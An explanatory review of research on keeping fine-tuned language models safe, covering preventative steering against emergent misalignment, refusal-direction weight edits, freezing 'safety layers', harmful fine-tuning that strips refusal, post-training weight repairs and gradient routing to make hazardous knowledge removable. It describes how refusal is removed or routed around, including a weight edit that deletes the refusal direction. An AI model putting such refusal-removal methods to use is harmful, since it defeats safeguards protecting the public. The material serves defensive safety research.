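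The simple example also leaves out other ways a model can learn a trait. In a separate test without steering, Grant and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that lay along the trait's direction. This would keep *w* at 0 in the example, but the real model still scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 when the signal was left unchanged. It presumably learned the trait through other directions.

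### Deleting the direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning instead deletes an unwanted concept's directions from the activations throughout training. In the example, the projection would be 0 whatever the weights produced, so changing *w* could not reduce the error. The model therefore has to fit the data without using the concept, whereas preventative steering lets it use the trait during training.

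Nadaf tested a similar method on Qwen2.5-14B. To find the directions, Nadaf ran the original model on identical answers, preceded by a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and compared the activations. Fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow field made 27.7% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions misaligned. Deleting the directions during fine-tuning reduced that share to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

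Deleting the directions was less effective when done only after training, while the model wrote its answers. This removed about 36% of the misalignment. The directions overlapped with the Assistant Axis, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565, but the misalignment rate was still zero when Nadaf removed this overlap before deleting the directions during training.

However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, and its score for this fell from 0.902 to zero. This score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the experiment cannot distinguish preventing misalignment from removing the model's ability to play any bad character.

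A milder method penalises the unwanted directions instead of deleting them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose autoencoder features that could both cause and repair misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. For a feature that promotes misalignment, they added this penalty to the training loss:

λ · max(*z* − *z*₀, 0)²

Here *z* is the feature's current value, *z*₀ is its value in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If *z*₀ is 2, the penalty is λ when *z* is 3 and zero when *z* is 1. Like activation capping, the penalty acts only on one side of a limit.

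It reduced broad misalignment by 93% across six kinds of training data, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. But misalignment could return when training continued longer, apparently through other features or layers.

### What else the model fails to learn

A method that blocks all learning would be useless, because developers fine-tune a model to teach it something. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields, with and without preventative steering (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*). They wanted the model to learn the narrow behaviour without becoming misaligned elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

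| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steering | Same field, no steering | Same field, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Law | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering almost eliminated broad misalignment, but it also prevented much of the intended narrow learning in every field except code. The test was demanding because the wanted and unwanted behaviours were both harmful. Steering did not impair learning when the team taught the model to answer questions in Faroese. Accuracy was 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without it.

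Steering worked much worse during reinforcement learning. Without steering, training on mathematics problems raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" vector at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. This may be because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the vector changes those answers.

Developers can get similar protection by changing the training data instead of the activations. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% carefully chosen safe examples into it, broad misalignment fell by 94.3% on average, compared with 96.6% for steering, and the model still learned the narrow task.

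Steering can also block a harmless habit. Grant and colleagues put all the "evil" training answers in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, 99.4% of the model's writing was in capitals and it scored 91.9 for "evil". Steering at a strength of 2 reduced the capitals to 50.8% and the evil score to 37.5. Strengths of 3 or more blocked the evil trait almost completely, but they also blocked the capitals.

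Steering with one trait's vector can also affect another trait, but the effect can be much weaker in the other direction. At a strength of 5, the "evil" vector reduced the sycophancy score of a model trained on sycophantic data from 94.1 to 59.2. The sycophancy vector reduced the "evil" score of a model trained on "evil" data only from 91.7 to 81.4.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in nine experiments. In each, the training data taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as emergent misalignment. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often preserved less of the wanted one. On average, preventative steering struck a better balance than concept ablation, but the uncertainty was large. Overall, the evidence does not show that developers can keep out one trait without affecting others, though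 the side effects are sometimes small.

### An audit of refusal

Earlier tests of preventative steering for sycophancy and hallucination had checked general knowledge but not whether models still refused harmful requests. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, compared three conditions:

- fine-tuning on data that show the trait, without steering
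- the same fine-tuning with preventative steering, at strengths up to 3
- the original model with the vector subtracted at run time, without fine-tuning

They used three safety benchmarks. HarmBench gives the share of harmful requests that succeed, StrongREJECT scores the answers to such requests, and XSTest measures how often the model complies with unsafe prompts. The table shows the HarmBench results in percent and how much of the unwanted trait remained at a steering strength of 3. Without steering, trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

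| Model and trait | Trait remaining | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Harmful requests that succeed, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

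Steering against hallucination made the models refuse far more often, even though they still hallucinated heavily. Much of the increase may be because steering kept the training data from weakening refusal, which fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to do by itself. A model that learns to answer when it should admit ignorance may also become less willing to decline harmful requests.

Results sometimes differed between benchmarks. With hallucination steering, HarmBench and StrongREJECT results approached zero in both Qwen models, but the models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. With sycophancy steering, Qwen2.5-14B did not change on HarmBench and improved slightly on StrongREJECT, from 67% to 61%, but its compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Llama did slightly worse on HarmBench and slightly better on XSTest.

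Tests of general knowledge and coherence would not have revealed any of this, because those scores hardly changed. The small sycophancy effects could be due to chance, since each result comes from one run and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The large hallucination effects are more convincing because they appeared in all three models. The audit cannot show whether preventative steering is safer than steering at run time, because the team measured only the trait and coherence for run-time steering.

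To separate the effects of steering from those of the data, a developer would need to run several safety benchmarks on the original model, the steered model and a model fine-tuned on the same data without steering. Repeated runs would show how much of a change comes from chance, and steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much comes from adding any vector of that size. The developer would also need to measure the skill that fine-tuning is meant to teach and other traits that the vector might affect.

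The tests should also vary the system prompt. Grant and colleagues found that most of the "evil" behaviour remaining after training disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, so a test with a new prompt could make a model look safer than it is. Prompts can also bring a trait back. Riché and colleagues found that some models trained with inoculation prompting, which uses an instruction to misbehave instead of the vector, became misaligned when a later prompt told them not to be evil.

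### Steering written into the weights

Developers can also write steering into the weights before fine-tuning, but later training may undo its effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied this in August 2026 with an edit that removes refusal. They changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − *a* · *d*(*d*ᵀW)

Here *d* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and *a* sets how much of it to remove. Suppose *d* is (1, 0), *a* is 1, and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The edit changes the first row to (0, 0). The input (1, 1) used to give (3, 3) and now gives (0, 3), which has no component along the refusal direction.

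The team edited five models and then trained every weight in them. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning on a general set of questions and answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals, and another with reinforcement learning from a model that scored its answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning without the edit |
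|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal in every model, while reinforcement learning restored very little. The two used different data and settings, so the results do not show that one type of training preserves the edit better. In SOLAR, refusal returned to its original level, but the unedited model refused even more after the same training (79% of requests), so the edit still had some effect.

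Yet fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights in any run. Suppose a later layer in the example computes a refusal score as 1 times the first number plus 0 times the second. The edit lowers this score from 3 to 0. If fine-tuning changes the 0 in the later layer to 1, the score returns to 3 without any change to W′. Glass and colleagues did not identify the mechanism in the real models, or test whether removing the refusal direction again would still work.

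They conclude that an edit loses its effect when the training data oppose it. A second edit, which made answers shorter, partly supports this. The data contained few examples that opposed this edit, and the three Llama models kept their short answers after supervised fine-tuning. But SOLAR's answers grew from 72 tokens to 128, about their original length, so opposition in the data cannot easily explain every case. They also did not vary the share of refusals in the data, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

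The return of refusal made these models safer, but an edit that adds a safeguard might fade in the same way. A developer would need to retest the model's behaviour after any further fine-tuning, because checking the weights alone may not reveal the change. The edit that removed refusal was still almost fully intact in the weights of all five models, including Qwen3-14B, which was again refusing 86% of harmful requests.

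## Freezing the layers that carry refusal

Fine-tuning a model for a new task often weakens its refusal of harmful requests, even when the developers don't intend it to. One proposed remedy is to find the layers that carry refusal and freeze their weights. Freezing can prevent some accidental damage, but it has mostly failed to stop people who set out to remove refusal.

### Why fine-tuning weakens refusal

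Harmless-looking training data can weaken refusal. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of HarmBench's harmful requests that succeeded rose from 3.5% to 18.5%. It was 39% when they instead used the 1,000 examples their method rated riskiest, and zero with the 1,000 it rated safest.

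One reason may be that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) argues. A model usually continues the way it began, refusing after "I can't" and helping after "Sure, here is". Fine-tuning on questions that all get direct answers makes openings like "Sure, here is" more likely.

The damage is also visible in the activations. Refusal depends largely on one direction, or a few related ones, in the residual stream, so training that shifts activations along them can weaken it. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracked such directions while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on only ten harmful examples. The activations for harmful requests had shrinking components along the original directions as training went on. The refusal directions found in the fine-tuned model had also rotated away from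 the original ones.

A growing share of the change that training pushed for also lay along the refusal directions. For example, if refusal lies along (1, 0) and training pushes an activation by (−3, 4), the part along the refusal direction has length 3 and the whole change has length 5, so the share is 0.6. These measures all changed together as the model complied with more harmful requests. This fits Asif and Amiri's explanation but doesn't show which change caused the others.

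### Earlier uses of freezing and unfreezing

Developers froze layers long before they used the method for safety, mostly to keep a model from losing what it had learned. In 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder popularized gradual unfreezing for language models. Their method first trains only the last layer, which holds the least general knowledge. After each pass through the data, it unfreezes the next layer down, until the whole network is training. The early layers, which hold the most general knowledge, therefore change last.

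Later methods select individual weights or groups of weights to freeze. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) describes one that freezes all the weights that multiply certain inputs, to protect a model's existing abilities while it learns a new language. Another method trains the attention blocks and freezes the MLPs, while Aguilar's own method freezes attention first. Developers evidently do not yet agree on which parts of a transformer to freeze.

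### Locating the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, applied freezing to refusal. They first compared how four models processed pairs of questions, either two harmless ones or a harmless one and a malicious one. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two questions' activations at the last token. In the middle layers, a clear gap in similarity opened between the two kinds of pair, so the models were by then treating malicious questions differently. A comparison with the base versions of three of the models suggested that safety training had created this gap.

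To find the exact boundaries, the team used over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, such as "How to kill the process?" They multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a number above 1, counted how many harmless questions the model refused, then extended the range by one layer and counted again. Adding a layer that contributes to refusal should raise the count, while adding an unrelated layer weakens the effect. If amplifying layers 6 to 11 produces 40 refusals, layers 6 to 12 produce 50, and layers 6 to 13 produce 45, the upper boundary is layer 12.

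This procedure placed the safety layers at 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 in Llama 2 7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3 mini. The exact location may depend on the method. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* scaled one layer at a time and found that the 13th had the largest effect in Llama 3 8B, although it tested no layer before the 11th.

Li and colleagues then introduced Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which freezes the safety layers and trains the others. They report that it preserved much more of the models' safety than full fine-tuning did, with similar performance on the new task and less computation.

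### Fixed weights and changing inputs

A layer with frozen weights can still produce a different output for the same request if training changes the layers before it. Suppose a frozen unit computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), and a harmful request gives it the input (2, 1). It outputs 1, which later layers use as a signal to refuse. If training changes the earlier layers so that the same request gives the unit the input (1, 1), it outputs 0.

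Training can also change the later layers so that they ignore the unit's output. Freezing a band of layers in the middle of a network, as SPPFT does, prevents neither of these changes.

In September 2026, Aguilar tested the effect of changing inputs in VGG-8, a small image-recognition network that had learned to classify photographs of everyday objects and animals and then learned to read house numbers. Aguilar froze some of the network's units and compared a version that kept all connections with one that cut the connections from trainable units to frozen ones. The second version kept the connections from frozen units to trainable ones so that the new task could still use old features.

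With 55% of the units frozen, accuracy on the photographs after training was 43.81% when Aguilar cut the incoming connections and 5.74% when those connections remained. The frozen weights were equally protected in both versions, so most of the loss must have come from changes in the frozen units' inputs.

The choice of units also mattered. When Aguilar froze random units, accuracy was only 5.35% even with the incoming connections cut. The successful version gave each unit *i* a score for how costly it would be to remove:

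value = *Nc*ᵢ / (*E* − *c*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector multiplied by its typical activation, *N* is the number of units in the layer, and *E* is the sum of their *c* values. If three units have *c* values of 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 4.5, about 1.3 and about 0.3, so the first is the most important to freeze.

Freezing more units protected the old task better. With 70% of units frozen, the network kept 57.33% accuracy on the photographs and still read about 81% of the house numbers correctly. With 40% frozen, its accuracy on the photographs was only 18.54%, lower than the 32.56% it kept when the whole network was trained at a twentieth of the learning rate.

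### Selecting weights in a transformer

In a transformer, a developer cannot simply cut these connections, because every block reads the same residual stream and adds to it. Aguilar fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with some of its MLP units frozen and traced what changed the frozen units' inputs. Attention accounted for about 49% of the change and trainable MLP units for 27%. The remaining 24% came from other frozen units, whose outputs changed because their inputs did.

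Aguilar's method for this case, part of an approach called Guarded Freezing, freezes all attention weights and then the MLP weights whose updates would disturb the output most. It scores the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* as follows:

drift-value = *r*ᵢ² · mean(*x*ⱼ²)

The number *r*ᵢ measures how strongly output *i* affects the next step of the computation, and *x*ⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies. If training adds 0.1 to a weight, the output changes by 0.3 when the input is 3 and by 0.1 when the input is 1. Because the formula squares these effects, a weight with input 3 scores nine times as high as one with input 1 when *r* is the same. Computing the scores takes a single run of the model on a few short texts, with no training.

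Aguilar then taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B. To measure how much earlier knowledge the model retained, Aguilar used its lowest accuracy across three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Frozen weights | Lowest accuracy on old tasks (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.7 | – |
| None | 26.3 | 98.8 |
| Attention | 35.6 | 99.0 |
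| Attention and a random 35.2% of MLP weights | 42.6 | 99.4 |
| Attention and the 35.2% of MLP weights with the highest scores | 50.2 | 99.0 |

Full fine-tuning left the model doing little better than guessing, partly because Aguilar chose a learning rate that would cause a lot of forgetting. Freezing attention and selected MLP weights prevented most of this loss without interfering with the new facts. About half the benefit of freezing MLP weights came from freezing any of them at all, and the rest from choosing the right ones. Empirical Fisher, an older score based on gradients, did about equally well at 51.1%.

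The best weights to freeze can change during training, so Aguilar also tried recalculating the selection every 20 passes through the data, which frees some weights and freezes others. After 160 passes in another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, this improved the Fisher method by 4.1 percentage points, to 44.1%. Drift-value reached 44.3% with a selection made once at the start.

These scores measure general ability. A method that preserves performance on science questions may not preserve refusal, which Aguilar did not test.

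### A hundred harmful examples

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether freezing protects refusal when someone who knows which layers are frozen deliberately fine-tunes a model on harmful examples. The tests used six models from four families.

To decide which layers to freeze, they first removed refusal by fine-tuning the model with no layers frozen. They then replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original model's, at every token (activation patching). If refusal returns, the original activations at that layer contain what the model needs to refuse, and the altered weights in later layers don't prevent it. They recorded the lowest layer at which patching restored at least half of the recoverable refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 17 on average in one set of runs and layer 15 in another.

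The researchers then froze every layer up to the depth they had measured and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. The frozen layers still produced the same output for a given prompt, so training could remove refusal only by changing how later layers used that output.

The table shows the results with 100 harmful examples, as percentages over three runs. Refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model answered coherently with a standard refusal phrase. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, labeled answers as safe or unsafe.

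| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal, original model | Refusal, trained with freezing | Unsafe answers, trained without freezing | Unsafe answers, trained with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | First 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | First 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | First 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
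| Qwen2.5-14B | First 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | First 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Refusal almost disappeared in every model, just as it had without freezing. In Yi, training needed only the last eight layers to remove it.

Lee and colleagues also froze the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published for four models. Refusal rates after harmful fine-tuning were between 0% and 19%, compared with more than 92% in the original models. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere preserved about as much refusal.

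It is unclear how directly this contradicts the earlier results. Lee and colleagues say the results differ because Li and colleagues tested SPPFT only on ordinary data and on backdoor data, which teach a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the SPPFT paper, also mentions only these two threats. But Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* also list a test with harmful data, and report far fewer harmful answers with SPPFT than with full fine-tuning. The two teams may have used different harmful data or different amounts of it.

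### Where the damage went

To find out how training had worked around the frozen layers, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on Llama-3.1-8B with different numbers of layers frozen.

| Frozen layers | Lowest layer at which original activations restored refusal, in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, 29 or later |
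| 0–27 | 30 or later in all three |

Without freezing, putting the original activations back at layer 15 was enough to restore refusal. When the team froze layers 0 to 17 during training, doing the same at layers 18, 21 or 24 had almost no effect, and refusal returned only at layers 27 and 28. The damage that stopped the model from refusing had moved to later layers, which had not prevented recovery before. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 made no difference, because training could still damage the same layers as before.

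Training also made larger changes to the weights that were not frozen. With the most layers frozen, the total change was about half as large as in unrestricted training, but the average change to each trainable matrix was more than 1.5 times as large.

A test in the opposite direction supports this account. Copying activations at layer 28 from the damaged model into the original model cut refusal from 93–95% to zero. Copying them from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 78–85%, so replacing activations at that layer does not by itself destroy refusal.

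The evidence that the damage moves is weaker in the other five models. The recovery point was two to nine layers above the frozen ones, but it had to be above them, because the frozen layers were identical to the original model's.

The damaged models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the original Llama model's activations and applied it to the damaged versions. It ranked the two kinds of request correctly at least 89% of the time, although its scores had shifted so much that the original cut-off often no longer worked. This difference probably comes mostly from pretraining, because probes did almost as well on base models that had never received safety training. Safety training may therefore have mainly connected the difference to refusal, and fine-tuning can break that connection in many places.

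### Safer answers without refusal

Freezing reduced harm in all six models, according to Llama Guard's ratings. The effect was small in Llama-3.1-8B but large in OLMo-2-13B, where the share of unsafe answers fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network barely reduced harm, so the layers the researchers had located did matter.

The two measures differ because a model can avoid helping without using a standard refusal phrase. With freezing, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe even though they had no such phrase rose from 7% to 30% across the six models. These answers were fluent, and two thirds included an explicit legal or ethical warning. In one case, the model turned a request to teach people online harassment into a question, then answered that it is best to be respectful and kind. Counting only standard refusals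 therefore understates how useful freezing was, although most answers from four of the six models were still unsafe in every run.

Freezing everything except the last layer worked in two of the six models. OLMo-2-13B still refused 90–96% of harmful requests and gave no unsafe answers, and OLMo-2-7B refused 66–73%. In the other four models, refusal fell to 13% or less. Such a strict freeze also leaves a developer little room to teach the model anything new.

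### Accidental contamination and deliberate tampering

Freezing works much better when the training data contain only a few harmful examples. With five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 5% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, but 91–96% when Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 layers. When they froze the last 18 layers instead, it refused only 16–24%. The protection from freezing the first 18 layers held with ten harmful examples but collapsed with 25.

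The limit varied between models. OLMo-2-7B still refused 95–98% of harmful requests after training on 25 examples with its early layers frozen, compared with 10–18% without freezing. Freezing preserved refusal only partly in Tulu (21–52%) and Qwen (33–60%) after training on the same number of examples. In Yi, freezing either the early or the late layers worked well with ten examples, so it hardly mattered which were frozen.

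A company that offers fine-tuning is more likely to receive a mostly legitimate dataset with some harmful examples. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, some harmful and the rest ordinary. The results are percentages over three runs.

| Harmful share of the data | Refusal, no freezing | Refusal, freezing | Unsafe answers, no freezing | Unsafe answers, freezing |
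|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 78–94 | 8–16 |
| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 82–98 | 42–66 |
| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 98–100 | 64–86 |

With 5% harmful data, freezing preserved most of the model's refusal behavior, and the model still learned the legitimate task almost as well as it did without freezing. This would help a customer whose dataset accidentally contained a few bad examples. With 15% harmful data, most of the protection was gone.

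The experiment does not show whether the share of harmful examples or their number matters more. In a dataset of 100, 5% is five examples, and freezing also protected refusal when the model trained on five harmful examples alone. A dataset of 10,000 with the same share would contain 500 harmful ones. A company can't conclude from these results that freezing protects refusal whenever less than 5% of the data is harmful.

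Someone who wants to remove refusal can get around freezing by using more harmful data. Freezing also works only when the provider controls the training, so it would be a poor defence for a model whose weights are public, since anyone with a copy can train every layer. A provider could reasonably use it to limit accidental loss of refusal, alongside data filters and safety tests on the finished model.

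### Constraining the update

Other methods let every layer change but restrict the direction of the change. Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard leaves the original weights frozen and trains small additions to the activations. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = mean ‖P(*h̃* − *h*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *h̃* is the activation after the addition, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. If refusal lies along (1, 0), a change of (−2, 3) has a penalty of 4, while a change of (0, 3) has none. Training can therefore fit the new task by changing the second number, without weakening refusal by changing the first.

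Asif and Amiri report that harmful requests succeeded about as rarely on the fine-tuned models as on the originals, and that the fine-tuned models performed competitively on the new tasks. The method has two possible weaknesses. It calculates the penalty on the fine-tuning data, which may contain no harmful requests, so the additions could behave differently on such requests. Later layers could also turn a change in the second number into a change in refusal, and Asif and Amiri cite evidence that perpendicular directions can affect each other.

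In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) freeze combinations of weights instead of individual ones. Suppose a unit has the weights (3, 4), and harmful requests give it the input (0.6, 0.8). Its output is 3×0.6 + 4×0.8 = 5. If a developer freezes only the first weight, training can still reduce the second to 0, which lowers the output to 1.8.

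The same weights also equal 5 times (0.6, 0.8) plus 0 times the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). If the developer freezes the 5 and training changes the 0 to 2, the weights become (4.6, 2.8). Both weights have changed, but the output for the input (0.6, 0.8) is still 5. AlphaEdit protects old facts in a similar way.

Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, finds directions from the model's activations on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then freezes the combinations that most affect the model's ability to produce those refusals. Kim and colleagues compared it with ordinary freezing by fine-tuning a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B on a new task, then testing the model with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Lower scores mean safer behaviour.

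| Method | Share frozen | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 53.84 |
| Freezing individual weights | 10% | 33.95 |
| Freezing individual weights | 30% | 21.44 |
| Freezing individual weights | 50% | 18.43 |
| WSR-Tune | 10% | 14.67 |

WSR-Tune did better with 10% frozen than ordinary freezing did with 50%, which leaves more of the network free to learn. But it still fixes the unit's response only to particular inputs. If training changes the earlier layers so that a harmful request no longer produces (0.6, 0.8), the unit's output can change too. The comparison also covers refusal lost while learning a legitimate task, which is easier to prevent than loss from deliberate tampering.

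A provider can also repair the weights after training. Lee and colleagues split the total change to each weight matrix into rank-one parts and removed the two largest. In four models that had undergone short training runs, this restored refusal to between 76% and 100%. The repair worked less well after longer training in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal recovered to 85% after one pass through the harmful data but only 34% after eight. When the training was designed to defeat the repair, refusal stayed at zero.

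Another repair kept only the part of each change that fitted the difference between the safety-trained model and its base version. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, this restored refusal to 80–96%, compared with 28–78% from simply shrinking the change to the same size. Against the two attacks designed to defeat the earlier repair, both methods restored refusal to 92% or more, which suggests that most of the benefit in those cases came from making the change smaller. At that setting, the method kept only 8–17% of the change by size. The training data were entirely harmful, so the test could not measure how much legitimate learning would survive.

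## Confining knowledge to modules that can be removed

Freezing layers during fine-tuning can help a model keep refusing harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the model. Developers can instead prepare to remove that knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. They reserve part of the network for a sensitive subject and train the model to store most of what it learns about the subject in that part. They can later delete the part for most users and keep it for those they trust, such as a vetted biosecurity laboratory.

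Most of these subjects are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can do good or harm. Virology, for example, can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Removing a whole field is a much larger task than editing single facts, because the knowledge comes from many texts and overlaps with the rest of science.

### Filtering and unlearning

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject is data filtering, which leaves texts on that subject out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that combines simple rules with a classifier trained on documents labelled by experts. Filtered models are hard to retrain on the missing subject, but each has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants versions with and without virology must pretrain two models.

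Filtering also depends on identifying hazardous texts accurately. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The filter therefore discards over 8% of the training data, much of it harmless.

Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it further to lose the knowledge. A standard method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps its activations on other text close to their old values. This disrupts the model's use of the knowledge without necessarily erasing it from the weights, and a little fine-tuning often brings it back.

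### Routing gradients

In each training step, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying parts of this gradient by a mask that depends on the text. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it. The whole network still makes the prediction, but only chosen parts learn from it.

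Suppose the correct next word in a virology text should get a score of 5, but the general weights contribute 2 and a reserved module contributes 0. Ordinary training might divide the missing 3 equally between them, raising their contributions to 3.5 and 1.5. If a mask stops the general weights from learning, they stay at 2 and the module rises to 3. The total is 5 in both cases, but deleting the module leaves a score of 3.5 after ordinary training and 2 after masked training.

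Cloud and colleagues call the full procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They add units to the network, route the gradients from selected text to these units during training, and then delete them. A short period of training on ordinary text repairs the damage caused by the deletion.

In their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 1.69 on hazardous-biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion at first damaged the whole model. The team then trained the model briefly on web text and retrained it on two biology examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text.

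### Absorption

The biology loss remained 0.17 higher even when Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement. Routing a few words had evidently moved knowledge about related words too. In another model, they routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The worked example shows how it could happen. Suppose the module already contributes 3 on virology text, and the model then trains on an unlabelled virology text with the module running and no mask. The score is already 5, so the general weights have no error left to correct. If the module had been off, the general weights would have had to learn the missing 3. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in DEMix, an earlier design that runs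 only one subject's module at a time.

Absorption matters because no developer can label every hazardous passage. If the classifier misses a passage, filtering lets the model learn from it as it would from any other text, but routing can still put much of what the model learns from it in the removable part.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge ends up outside the removable module. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage fell as model size grew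 from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The gradients partly explain why so little Spanish leaked into the remaining weights. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, but the two languages changed the remaining weights by similar amounts. The size of the updates therefore cannot fully explain the result, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that their direction also matters.

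### Selective gradient masking on Wikipedia

The method in that experiment was selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025. It reserves some attention heads and MLP units in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as the target subject, the whole network runs, but only the reserved weights learn.
- On text labelled as general, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the others must manage without them.
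- On unlabelled text, everything runs and learns as usual.

Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the activations, which also changes the gradients that earlier layers receive. SGTM calculates the full gradient and then discards the updates to the general weights, which does less harm to what the model learns.

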